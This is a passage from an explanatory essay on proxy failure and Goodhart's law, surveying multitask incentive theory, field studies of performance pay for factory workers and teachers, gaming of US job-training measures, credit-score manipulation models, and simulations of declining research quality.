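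The principal can avoid this by redesigning the jobs. Suppose that one teacher does only test preparation, with a bonus of 2 per hour, and another does only other teaching, on a fixed wage. They work 12 and 10 hours, and the value is √120, or about 11. If both teachers did both tasks under the same bonus, the value would be zero. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of two identical workers, the employer should make each task one person's responsibility and give the tasks that are hardest to measure to the same worker. That worker then has a less strenuous job and weaker incentives. Holmström and Milgrom admit that the model exaggerates how freely employers can separate tasks. For instance, an employer can't make one person responsible for a packer's speed and another for the packer's care.

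Another remedy is to limit what else the agent may do. An employer has more reason to forbid private phone calls by a clerk on a fixed salary than by a salesperson on commission, who loses money by making them at work. In the model, the weaker the reward for the main job, the more private activities the employer should ban. The employer may even have to ban the more valuable of two private activities, if that is the one people would spend too long on. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

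Ownership can also balance incentives. When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King ran about 30 per cent of their restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. According to the theory, franchisees can have strong incentives to sell because they also own the restaurant's long-term value and so have a reason to look after it. A salaried manager with the same incentives might let the restaurant run down. Similarly, electronics firms were most likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, where they found it hard to measure what each person had sold. These patterns fit the theory, but they were already known, and other theories of the firm also explain some of them.

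### Speed and care in Chinese factories

Factory work is a good place to look for effort substitution because the same worker controls both speed and care. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices or fitting parts into clocks. Their managers recorded each worker's output, but inspected at most 5 per cent of the products and did not trace mistakes to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

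After a baseline period, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 per cent above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped, usually the next day. None of the workers knew they were in an experiment.

The bonus raised output by 16 per cent compared with encouragement alone. The average defect rate, measured as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, was 1.2 per cent with encouragement and 1.6 per cent with the bonus, an increase of about a third. After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues put the increase at 72 per cent. This estimate needs some caution, because about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects and the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms.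 They report that the size of this number did not affect the results.

Some effort did leave the unmeasured task, but far less than in the pure model, where workers would have stopped taking care altogether. Output minus defects still rose. If each unit allowed only one mistake, a group that made 100 units with 1.2 defects under encouragement would have made about 116 units with 1.9 defects under the bonus. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm would have lost only if one defect did more harm than 20 good units did good. Small lapses in care did not make the products worthless, so the argument for a fixed wage does not apply here.

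Nearly all of the effect came from the three firms that normally paid a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their workers' output by 29 per cent and their defect rate by 97 per cent. At the two firms that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the defect rate did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong and colleagues (2018) again find a significant trade-off only among workers on flat wages. In their model, extra effort becomes harder at an increasing rate, so people who already work hard for a piece rate respond less to a further bonus. But base pay was not randomly assigned, and the firms may have differed in other ways. The results for piece-rate workers are also weak evidence against substitution, since the bonus hardly changed their output.

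Many earlier studies found little or no substitution. Hong and colleagues suspect this was because someone could see the quality of the work, even when quality wasn't rewarded. In one well-known study of piece rates, workers who installed car windscreens badly had to redo the job at their own cost. In an experiment at an economics journal, referees earned money for submitting reports on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. A principal may therefore be able to protect an unrewarded task just by monitoring it.

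The swap between groups also provides a test of crowding out. After the bonus ended, workers who had received it first still produced 8 per cent more than in the baseline period, and their defect rate was not significantly different from the baseline. Any crowding out was too weak to detect, though a single day of bonus pay is a mild test.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 schools in need of help. Upper-grade teachers could win goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary, if their school as a whole did well or improved a lot on the district exams. A pupil who missed an exam counted as having a very low score, so that teachers would have no reason to push weak pupils out.

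Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) found that in the second year these schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a typical pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.) About two-thirds of this gain came from more of the enrolled pupils sitting the exams. Exam scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The charity also gave pupils a separate exam that had no link to the prizes. It consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions, whereas the district exams were almost all multiple choice. The estimated effect on the charity's exam was close to zero.

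The teachers' behaviour matches these results. Schools with prizes held more test preparation sessions, but their teachers did not come to school more often or assign more homework. Three-quarters of the teachers said they were assigning more homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more than pupils in the comparison schools did.

This is proxy failure without much sign of effort substitution. Glewwe and colleagues point out that if test preparation had taken effort away from other teaching, the broader measures of learning should have fallen, and they did not. A likely reason is that teachers held the preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, so the sessions took no time from ordinary lessons. The Kenyan teachers resemble the typist in the basic model, who adds useless tapping without reducing useful typing, whereas the Chinese workers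 had to fit speed and care into the same hour. However, the Kenyan estimates are imprecise, and even the difference between the effects on the two kinds of exam is not statistically significant.

In the year after the prizes ended, the schools' scores on the formula and the share of pupils who took the exams returned to about the level of the comparison schools. This is what we would expect if teachers had stopped responding to the prizes, and there is no sign that two years of prizes had made them less willing to teach.

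### Bonuses for teachers in Andhra Pradesh

In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied 300 rural government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 of them, each teacher could earn a bonus for the progress of their own pupils in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the progress of the whole school. The remaining 100 had no bonus. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of a year's salary.

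The researchers also tested science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. One teacher typically taught every subject to a grade, so teachers could easily have shifted time from these two subjects to maths and language. If tasks compete for the same hours, scores in science and social studies should have fallen.

Instead, they rose. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths, 0.17 in language, 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies. Their teachers were absent as often as those in the other schools, but more of them reported giving practice tests and extra homework, and 16 per cent mentioned extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 per cent in the schools without bonuses. As in Kenya, some of the extra effort did not take time away from ordinary lessons.

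Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute the gains in science and social studies to better maths and, above all, better language. A child who reads well will presumably do better on a social studies test. After they controlled for each pupil's progress in maths and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to the other two subjects. The one hint of substitution is in second-year science, where pupils in bonus schools did about 0.05 standard deviations worse than their progress in maths and language would predict, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. This analysis is less reliable than the main comparison because progress in maths and language was not randomly assigned.

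Glewwe and colleagues raise another possibility, that pupils had learned to take multiple-choice tests and used this skill in every subject. But Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that in maths and language the gains were generally about as large on questions that were not multiple-choice, and on questions that tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way.

### Tasks that help each other

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task can increase effort on another if doing the first makes the second easier for the agent. Suppose the extra cost for the earlier teacher, who dislikes doing too much of one thing, is *d*² instead of *d*²/8. A bonus of 2 on test preparation then leads to 5.75 hours of it and 5.25 hours of other teaching, more of both than on a fixed wage. The number *s* in the formula is now negative, so the best bonus is larger than the value of the rewarded task alone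 would justify.

The pupils' need for both tasks does not ensure that the teacher does both. In the original example, each hour of test preparation made other teaching more valuable, but the teacher still abandoned other teaching completely because the school paid for scores rather than value. Holmström and Milgrom point out that the best bonus depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's costs, while interactions in the principal's benefit have no similar effect.

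The Indian results seem to have a simpler explanation. The bonus schools apparently made no special effort in science or social studies, but the same hour of language teaching raised both the rewarded and the unrewarded scores. In the keystroke model's terms, the angle between proxy and goal was small. As a reason to expect this, Muralidharan and Sundararaman note that exams are so central to Indian schooling that good teaching and teaching to the test may not differ much. They also argue that bonuses do less harm where teachers would do little without them, as in the example with *h* willing hours. They cite a survey that found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching.

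Low effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the Kenyan teachers were absent about 20 per cent of the time, yet the prizes there produced few gains beyond the rewarded exams. The design of the rewards may matter too. The Kenyan prizes depended on whole-school results, and the Indian schools with whole-school bonuses gained 0.15 standard deviations in maths and language after two years, about as much as the Kenyan schools gained on the district exams. The Indian schools with individual bonuses gained 0.28. Multitask theory is consistent with both trials, but it did not predict the difference between them. Predicting it would have required measuring beforehand how readily teachers in each place shift effort between tasks.

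### Recent evidence and the use of judgement

A recent study from Portugal suggests that performance pay can sometimes worsen the outcome it is meant to improve. Martins and Ferreira (2025), in *Effects of individual incentive reforms in the public sector*, examined a reform that introduced individual performance pay and tournaments for teachers in state schools. They found lower national exam results and more grade inflation. Teachers may have moved effort away from teaching, and may also have helped each other less once they were competing. The study compares changes over time across schools and students without random assignment, so its evidence is weaker than that from the trials in Kenya and India.

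*Hierarchy and Performance Pay* reports a randomised trial across 131 tehsils (subdivisions of districts) in the government service that advises farmers in Punjab, Pakistan. When pay depended on digital records of activity, staff mainly made more repeat visits to the same farmers, presumably because this was easier than finding new ones. When supervisors instead distributed the bonuses at their own discretion, with light oversight from above, they scheduled more training sessions for farmers.

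Schools can use judgement in the same way. Brown's *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, a study of 230 Pakistani schools, found that bonuses based on managers' evaluations raised test scores about as much as bonuses based on the scores themselves. A manager who visits classrooms can also notice when a teacher has dropped the science project, so an evaluation can reward tasks that no test measures. But the manager's opinion then becomes a proxy too, and teachers may put effort into winning the manager's favour. Economists call such efforts influence activities, and Holmström and Milgrom include them among the things that bureaucracies try to restrict.

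## Job-training centres and credit scores: when a rewarded measure loses information

Agents can waste effort without making a measure less informative, as in the basic keystroke model and Derek Neal's example of test preparation. Goodhart's law is the stronger claim that the measure itself becomes less informative. This can happen, for example, when some agents game the measure more than others, because a high score may then reflect either good work or gaming.

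A US job-training programme is one of the best-documented cases of a measure losing information once it is rewarded. The mathematics comes from a part of contract theory that deals with agents' hidden traits.

### Closing a trainee's file at the right moment

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 left the training of poor and hard-to-employ Americans to more than 620 local centres. The Act aimed to raise trainees' lifetime earnings by more than the training cost. Nobody can observe this gain directly, because it depends on what the trainees would have earned without the training, so the Department of Labor used proxies. In the programme's first decade, the most important proxy was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file. Each centre had its own yearly standard, which the department adjusted for the local job market and the kind of people the centre served.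 Centres that beat their standard received a modest addition to their budget.

Centres could close a trainee's file after the last day of training. Under the previous programme, some centres had kept files open for two or three years after last seeing the trainees, apparently to avoid recording them as failures. The department therefore required centres to close the file of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days.

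Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the centres used the 90 days. If a trainee had a job when training ended, the centre typically closed the file at once, because people in this group often lost their jobs again. Otherwise, the centre waited until the trainee found a job, or closed the file on the last day allowed if the trainee found none. No other timing would have produced a higher employment rate. If the centres had been required to report on the day training ended, the rate would have been 20 per cent lower on average.

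Waiting might have been good for trainees, for instance if staff used the time to help them find work, but this doesn't easily explain what centres did at the end of the financial year. Suppose that a centre's standard is 64 per cent and that it has closed 100 files, 66 of them for people with jobs. It also has ten jobless trainees whose 90 days are not yet up. Closing their files now would lower its rate to 66 out of 110, or 60 per cent, and lose it the award, so it does better to wait for the new financial year. A centre with 80 successes out of 100 can close the ten files and still have a rate of 73 per cent, while a centre with 50 successes has no award to lose. Both do better to close the files now, so that the failures don't count against them next year. Real centres followed this pattern, closing the files of jobless trainees sooner when the centre was far above or far below its standard,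 although this has no obvious connection with what a trainee needs.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that this gaming harmed the programme's true goal rather than only changing the accounting. The centres that timed their reports most aggressively had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke explain that watching the files took up staff time that could have gone into training, which would be effort substitution. Another possible explanation is that badly run centres both gamed more and trained people worse.

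### Testing whether the measure got worse

Suppose that 60 per cent of the trainees at centre A and 50 per cent at centre B have jobs when training ends, and that A's training is better. If gaming through clever timing adds 10 points to both rates, it inflates the proxy, but A still leads by 70 to 60. If it adds 2 points at A and 15 at B, it also destroys information, because B now leads by 65 to 62 and the employment rate ranks the centres in the wrong order.

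Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, turned this idea into a statistical test. It estimates how closely the measure is associated with the organisation's true goal, and whether that association changes when the measure is introduced. In an earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming*, their hypothesis was that agents are gaming if the correlation falls. This before-and-after comparison is needed to tell closed proxy failure from open failure. When they applied the test to the training programme, they found weak evidence of a fall.

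The test can also miss real losses. If all centres gamed the measure equally, the correlation would stay the same however much staff time they wasted. The test requires an independent measure of the goal, which can be very expensive. In the training programme, a randomised trial of the effect on earnings covered only 16 centres, took seven years and by one estimate cost more than $21 million.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the programme's short-run measures were only weakly related to its long-run effects, and that better scores sometimes went with worse effects. This could be closed failure, but the measures may also have been poor from the start. Having a job on one particular day is weak evidence of lasting skills, even if nobody manipulates the date. A low correlation between a rewarded measure and the goal is therefore not enough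 to confirm Goodhart's law.

### How officials revised the measures

The department changed its measures several times over about 20 years.

| Period | What the department measured | How centres responded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1982 Act | Employment on the day the file closed, with no deadline | Kept some people on the books for years |
| 1980s | The same, with a 90-day limit | Closed files at the most favourable moment |
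| 1980s | Spending per trainee who had a job at the end | Favoured quick job placement over longer training, in the officials' view |
| From 1990 | Employment and earnings over the three months after the file closed | Often stayed in touch for 13 weeks, then stopped |
| From 2000 | Outcomes over six months, earnings before and after training, and satisfaction surveys | Not yet studied in 2003 |

The evidence on the 13 weeks comes from Courty and Marschke's telephone survey in early 1994. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant question said their staff kept track of former trainees until the 13 weeks were over. One centre rang them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. After that, the centres offered no help and made no contact. Some of this help may have led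 to lasting jobs, but the new measure may also have just moved the centres' attention from one date to another. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random date within a long period, so that centres could not prepare for a particular day.

The reforms of 2000 addressed a different problem. A centre could raise its employment rate by choosing applicants who would have found work anyway, or who already had it. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, between a quarter and a third had a job when they started, and many still had the same job when they finished. Judging centres by the change in trainees' earnings from before to after training makes this kind of selection less attractive. But earnings tend to dip just before people enter training, and would probably rise again even if the training were useless. According to Heckman and colleagues, the selection of promising applicants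 had little effect on the programme's efficiency.

Courty and Marschke read this history as trial and error, in which officials introduced a measure, centres learned to game it, and officials found out and changed it. The official notice that ended the cost measure supports this reading, since it cites the measure's "unintended effect of constraining the provision of longer-term training programs". But firms that sold classroom training had also lobbied against the cost measure, and there is no direct evidence that the department knew how centres were using the 90 days. Officials also learned slowly, with ten years between the last two rounds of reform.

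The history suggests that proxy failure is hard to predict with a formal theory. Staff who handled files every day knew ways of raising the numbers that officials in Washington had not thought of. Courty and Marschke conclude that nobody can observe beforehand how easy a measure is to game, so the only way to find a good measure is to try it out. After a trial, a theory could still help officials decide how much weight to give the measure.

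### Agents who differ in two ways

Credit scores are convenient to model mathematically. Borrowers can raise their scores by opening or closing accounts, for example, without becoming more likely to repay. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy (2024) quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, who worries that people now work so hard on their scores that the scores may no longer mean what they once did.

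*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) provides the central model. Each borrower has two traits that the lender cannot see. Quality, *q*, is the score the borrower would have if nothing depended on it, and *K* is the borrower's skill at gaming. The lender offers better terms for higher scores, and *b* is how much the terms improve per point.

A borrower who adds *z* points gains *bz* and pays a cost of *z*²/(2*K*), so gaming is cheaper for the skilled. The last point added brings in *b* and costs *z*/*K*, so the borrower stops at *z* = *bK*. The lender knows the average of *K* and can subtract the average boost from everybody's score. What remains is

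*x* = *q* + *bk*,

where *k* is the borrower's gaming skill compared with the average. Suppose that *q* and *k* are independent, and that each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The variance of the score is then 1 + *b*², and the share of it that comes from quality is

1/(1 + *b*²).

This share is 1 at *b* = 0, 0.5 at *b* = 1 and 0.2 at *b* = 2. The score becomes less informative about quality as the lender relies on it more. Courty and Marschke's test would detect this, because the correlation between score and quality falls from 1 at *b* = 0 to 0.71 at *b* = 1.

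As *b* rises, though, the score becomes a good measure of gaming skill. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik show that the same thing happens when the stakes rise for any other reason. They also show that letting more people see a score can make it less informative for those who already use it. If employers and landlords started checking credit scores, borrowers would have more reason to game them, and lenders might learn less from them.

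If all borrowers were equally good at gaming, *k* would be zero for everyone and lenders could infer quality perfectly from the score at any *b*. The score also remains informative if quality itself makes a high score easier to obtain, so that better borrowers always end up with higher scores. Biologists have used the same idea to explain costly signalling in animals.

Frankel and Kartik's model is about *hidden types*, unlike the multitask model of the typist and the teacher. In a multitask model, the principal wants the agent to do the right things, and the loss is misdirected effort. Frankel and Kartik's lender wants only to give each borrower the right terms, however borrowers spend their time. If everyone puts equal effort into gaming, there is a loss in the multitask model but none in theirs. So contract theory includes at least two models of proxy failure, and a case that fits one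 may not fit the other. Both seem to apply to the training centres, since gaming took up staff time and may also have made it harder to tell which centres were good.

### Why it can help to under-use the data

Suppose the lender wants each borrower's terms, *bx*, to be as close as possible to the borrower's quality, *q*. The expected squared error is the average of (*bx* − *q*)², which works out as

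(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

The first part is the error from responding too little to differences in quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

A naive lender analyses old scores, from a time when nothing depended on them, and finds that quality rises by 1 per point. The lender sets the weight *b* to 1, and borrowers start gaming. In the new scores, quality rises by only 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5 per point. The lender lowers *b* to 0.5, so borrowers game less and the next analysis gives 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where *b* = 1/(1 + *b*²). The lender is then making the best use of the scores that borrowers actually produce, so it has no reason to change *b*. The expected squared error is 0.32.

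A lender who can commit to *b* in advance does better with a weight of about 0.59, which gives an error of 0.29. The table divides the error into the part that remains even when the lender makes the best use of the scores and the part that comes from giving them too much or too little weight.

| Weight *b* | Share of score variance due to quality | Error from poor information | Error from the wrong weight | Total error |
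|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 |

The scores are perfect at *b* = 0, but the lender ignores them. At *b* = 1 the naive lender does no better than one who ignores the scores.

The lender does better by going below 0.68. At 0.68 it is already using the scores in the best way, so a slightly lower weight barely reduces accuracy. But the lower weight also makes borrowers game less, which improves the scores right away. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 adds 0.03 to the error from the wrong weight and removes 0.06 from the error due to poor information.

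Once borrowers have produced their scores expecting a weight of 0.59, the lender's best weight is 0.74, which would reduce the error to 0.26. But if borrowers expect the lender to raise the weight, they will game their scores more, and the weight will end up back at 0.68. Deliberately under-using the data therefore works only if the lender can credibly commit to the lower weight.

A dominant search engine might be able to make such a promise about its ranking formula, but a bank with many competitors probably can't. If it under-uses credit scores, it loses good customers to other banks, and borrowers keep gaming their scores because those banks still rely on them. Frankel and Kartik make the same argument about colleges and admissions tests, and suggest that more competition between colleges may make admissions less accurate. Colleges may stop requiring test scores for a different reason,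 however. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) explains such policies as a response to social pressure, since a college that doesn't see the scores can make the choices it prefers with less public disagreement.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9 per cent. The gain can be much larger if quality and gaming skill are strongly negatively correlated, which could happen on a shopping platform where the sellers who buy fake reviews also tend to have the worst products. In an extreme case, a lender or platform without commitment does hardly better than one that ignores the data, while one with commitment makes almost perfect decisions.

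A credit bureau might be able to supply some of the missing commitment. The economist Ian Ball studied an intermediary that combines several pieces of data into one score and can commit to its formula, but cannot control what lenders do with the score. The bureau can put less weight on the data that are easy to game. This would achieve nothing if the score used only one piece of data, because lenders could rescale it. Frankel and Kartik's example is that a score should rely more on the length of a credit history and less on how much of the available credit a person is using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

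### Gaming that the principal can subtract

Almost fifty years after Charles Goodhart first stated his law, he returned to it in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). Hennessy and Goodhart study a statistician who builds a prediction formula from clean historical data and then applies it to people who know the formula and can alter their data. Unlike Frankel and Kartik, they assume that the cost of altering the data is known and is the same function for everyone.

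Suppose the formula adds 2 points to the predicted outcome for each unit of some variable, and that anyone who artificially raises the variable by *a* units gives up the equivalent of 4*a*²/2 points. Everyone then raises it by half a unit, which makes every prediction 1 point too high. The statistician can correct this by subtracting 1 from each prediction. The formula's slope stays the same, and its predictions are as good as they were on the clean data.

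If the cost of inflating a variable depends on the percentage by which people inflate it, the statistician has to change the slope. Suppose the clean data give a slope of 0.75 and people respond to a slope of *s* by inflating their numbers by a fraction *s*. The correct slope is then 0.5, because people inflate their numbers by half, and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. For more complicated cases, Hennessy and Goodhart propose working out how the people in the old data would have manipulated their numbers in response to each candidate formula. The statistician then chooses the formula that predicts best on these altered data.

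The procedure makes Goodhart's law a solvable problem if the statistician knows what manipulation costs, but it does not eliminate the waste. In the first example, everyone pays 0.5 to raise their prediction by 1 point, which the statistician then subtracts. Nobody gains, but anyone who stopped would be marked down by 1 point for manipulation they had not done. A statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prevent this waste, so Hennessy and Goodhart argue that the formulas people use will have larger slopes than is good for society.

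Statisticians often limit the size of a formula's weights to stop it from fitting accidents in the old data. This also reduces manipulation, and so does averaging different formulas. Suppose one formula gives a weight of 1 to income, another gives a weight of 1 to savings, and income and savings are equally costly to manipulate. In the model, people's manipulation costs are proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 for either formula but 0.5 for their average, which gives income and savings a weight of 0.5 each.

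University grades can be inflated in a similar way, when students pick easy courses. Gans and Kominers (2026) argue in *What Does A Grade Mean?* that adjusting grades exactly for each course's difficulty would remove the direct incentive to do this. But ordinary letter grades don't contain enough information to make that adjustment, because they don't show whether a course was easy or its marking was generous.

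A lender may be able to get every borrower to game by the same amount, even when their costs of gaming differ and the lender can't see those costs. In one version of Gamba and Hennessy's model, a borrower can either leave the data alone or improve them by a fixed amount. If only half of the borrowers improve their data, the lender can't tell which half. But if the lender makes the score so important that everybody does it, the lender can subtract the fixed amount from everyone and recover the original information. Gamba and Hennessy find that a committed lender should therefore give the score more weight than the historical data would justify when the clean data are a strong predictor of repayment. When the data are a weak predictor, the lender should give the score less weight, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. The advice to under-use data thus depends on how people can game them.

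### When gaming skill is worth measuring

Frankel and Kartik's main result also assumes that the principal does not value skill at gaming the measure. This seems right for fake reviews, but a student who is good at preparing for an entrance exam may also be good at preparing for university exams.

Suppose that success at university depends equally on *q* and *k*. With nothing at stake, the test score is *q*, and its correlation with success is 0.71. Raising the stakes to *b* = 1 makes the score *q* + *k*, which correlates perfectly with success. More generally, success is (1 − κ)*q* + κ*k*, where κ is the weight on gaming skill. With the variances used here, if κ is below about 0.38, a university that can commit should give the test less weight than repeated re-fitting would produce, and if κ is higher, it should give the test more.

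Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested the effect of higher stakes in Brazil. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with a national exam, the ENEM, in different years. Many pupils in their last year of school took the ENEM anyway, because the government also used it to measure school quality. Similar pupils therefore took the same exam with little at stake in some states and years, and with a place at a top university at stake in others.

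When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and state schools grew by about 10 per cent, because pupils at private schools did better. The increase was especially large at private schools with a curriculum designed for test preparation. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed at university and graduated, with correlations rising by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the outcome. The correlations rose even among students on the same degree programmes, so the explanation isn't just that high scorers got into better universities. The results for later earnings were inconclusive, because the data covered only the first years of the students' careers.

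This is the opposite of what Goodhart's law would suggest. The likely reason is that the preparation went beyond exam tricks. Reyes and colleagues found that private-school pupils improved on a wide range of questions, and tended to improve most on the skills that best predicted success at university. The hidden-type model allows for this result, so it makes no general prediction about whether higher stakes make a measure less informative. That depends on what kind of skill gaming requires and whether the principal wants that skill. The Brazilian results also show that a measure can become more informative while becoming less equal.

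### Making a measure harder to game

Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that an obvious response to gaming, removing the parts of a measure that are easiest to manipulate, can sometimes increase it.

In a simplified example, suppose a score equals *q* + *hG*, where *q* is quality, *G* is a characteristic that people can raise with effort without improving quality, and *h* is the weight of *G* in the score. If *q* and *G* are independent and both have a variance of 1, the market will pay 1/(1 + *h*²) for each point of the score. One more unit of *G* adds *h* points, so it earns *h*/(1 + *h*²). At *h* = 3, this is 0.3. If the designers of the score reduce *h* to 1, it rises to 0.5, because each unit of *G* adds a third as many points but the market pays five times as much for each point. The reward for gaming begins to decline only when *h* falls below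 1, and it reaches 0.4 at *h* = 0.5. A partial reform of a very bad measure may therefore lead to more gaming than no reform.

This can happen where scores determine prices, such as interest rates or wages. Gans and Kominers find that it never happens where scores determine ranks, as when a university gives a fixed number of places to the applicants with the highest marks. A place is worth the same to an applicant however much the university trusts the exam, so improving the exam does not raise the reward. Removing some of the easily gamed material from a credit score could therefore backfire, while a similar change to a competitive entrance exam should reduce gaming from the start.

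## Scientists judged by publications: competition without a single principal

Nobody chose the reward rule for science, unlike in the earlier cases, where an employer, a charity, a government department or a lender did. A researcher's career depends on hiring committees, journals, reviewers and funders, who act separately but look at much the same numbers: how many papers the researcher has published, how often other papers cite them, and the *impact factor* of the journals they appeared in. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive.

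The goal is also hard to define. John and colleagues class academia as a "distributed" system, in which the goal may be a social agreement that changes over time. They cite two mathematical models of such systems. The second, by John's co-author Oliver Braganza, builds on the first.

### Bad methods without bad intentions

In the first model, Smaldino and McElreath (2016, *The natural selection of bad science*) try to explain why poor research methods survive despite decades of advice from statisticians. They assume that no scientist ever cheats or responds to incentives.

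Their model contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a *power*, *W*, which is its chance of recognising a true hypothesis, and a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which it spends on avoiding false positives. A false hypothesis passes the lab's test with probability

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*),

and in each period the lab starts a new study with probability

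*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

Careful labs therefore make fewer mistakes but run fewer studies. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Over 1,000 periods, the formulas give the following averages for a lab with a power of 0.8:

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
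| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

After each period, the program removes the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs, then draws another ten and copies the one with the most credit for publications. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change. The copying could represent a successful professor's students starting labs of their own.

The least careful lab in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one, so its methods spread. In the simulations, effort started at 75 and fell until false discoveries dominated the literature. When Smaldino and McElreath fixed effort and let power vary, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every hypothesis tested positive.

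The table also shows that true findings become more common as effort falls, which is an improvement if the only goal is to publish as many true findings as possible. The harm is to readers, who cannot tell which papers to believe, so this counts as proxy failure only if the goal also takes false findings into account.

### Replication and other remedies

Replication slowed the decline in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation but did not stop it. They made every replication publishable, at half the credit of a new finding, and gave a lab a penalty of 100 times the value of a publication whenever another lab failed to reproduce its result. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum. Heavy penalties can lower the average score of careless labs, but a few escape them by luck and end up with the highest scores of all. Since the simulation copies only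 the highest-scoring lab out of ten, these few labs affect the outcome more than the average does.

One of these simulations contained a mistake. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new version of the program, written without looking at the original code, that reproduced four of the five figures. The fifth, which shows what happens when labs' replication rates can evolve, did not match because the original code ignored each lab's own rate and always used the starting value. With the error fixed, replication climbs to almost 100 per cent of studies and then falls again, whereas the 2016 article reported a slow rise to 8 per cent.

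Judging by the numbers above, this is because a careful lab's new study yields a paper only one time in eight, while a replication always yields one worth half as much. Replication is therefore more rewarding at first, and careless replication is the most rewarding because it is quick. Once effort is so low that more than half of new studies come out positive, doing new studies becomes more rewarding than replicating. In *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error and stood by their conclusion, which Kohrt and colleagues also upheld.

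Changing what journals accept seems more promising. Smaldino and McElreath think their result holds as long as negative results are harder to publish or carelessness speeds up work. If journals gave negative results full credit, every study would produce a paper, and the careless lab's lead would shrink from almost ninefold to 1.6-fold. The pressure toward carelessness would be much weaker, but it would remain. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) extends the model to study this kind of reform.

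The evidence from real science is weaker than the theoretical argument. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the five decades. The result is consistent with selection for low-effort studies, but researchers who misunderstand statistics, or who knowingly cut corners, would produce the same pattern. The survey is also only loosely connected to the model, where "power" covers a lab's whole way of reaching conclusions and can be high even when samples are small.

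In a model by Higginson and Munafò, research groups do best for themselves by chasing novel results with small studies that have only 10 to 40 per cent statistical power, according to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole*.

### Braganza's model

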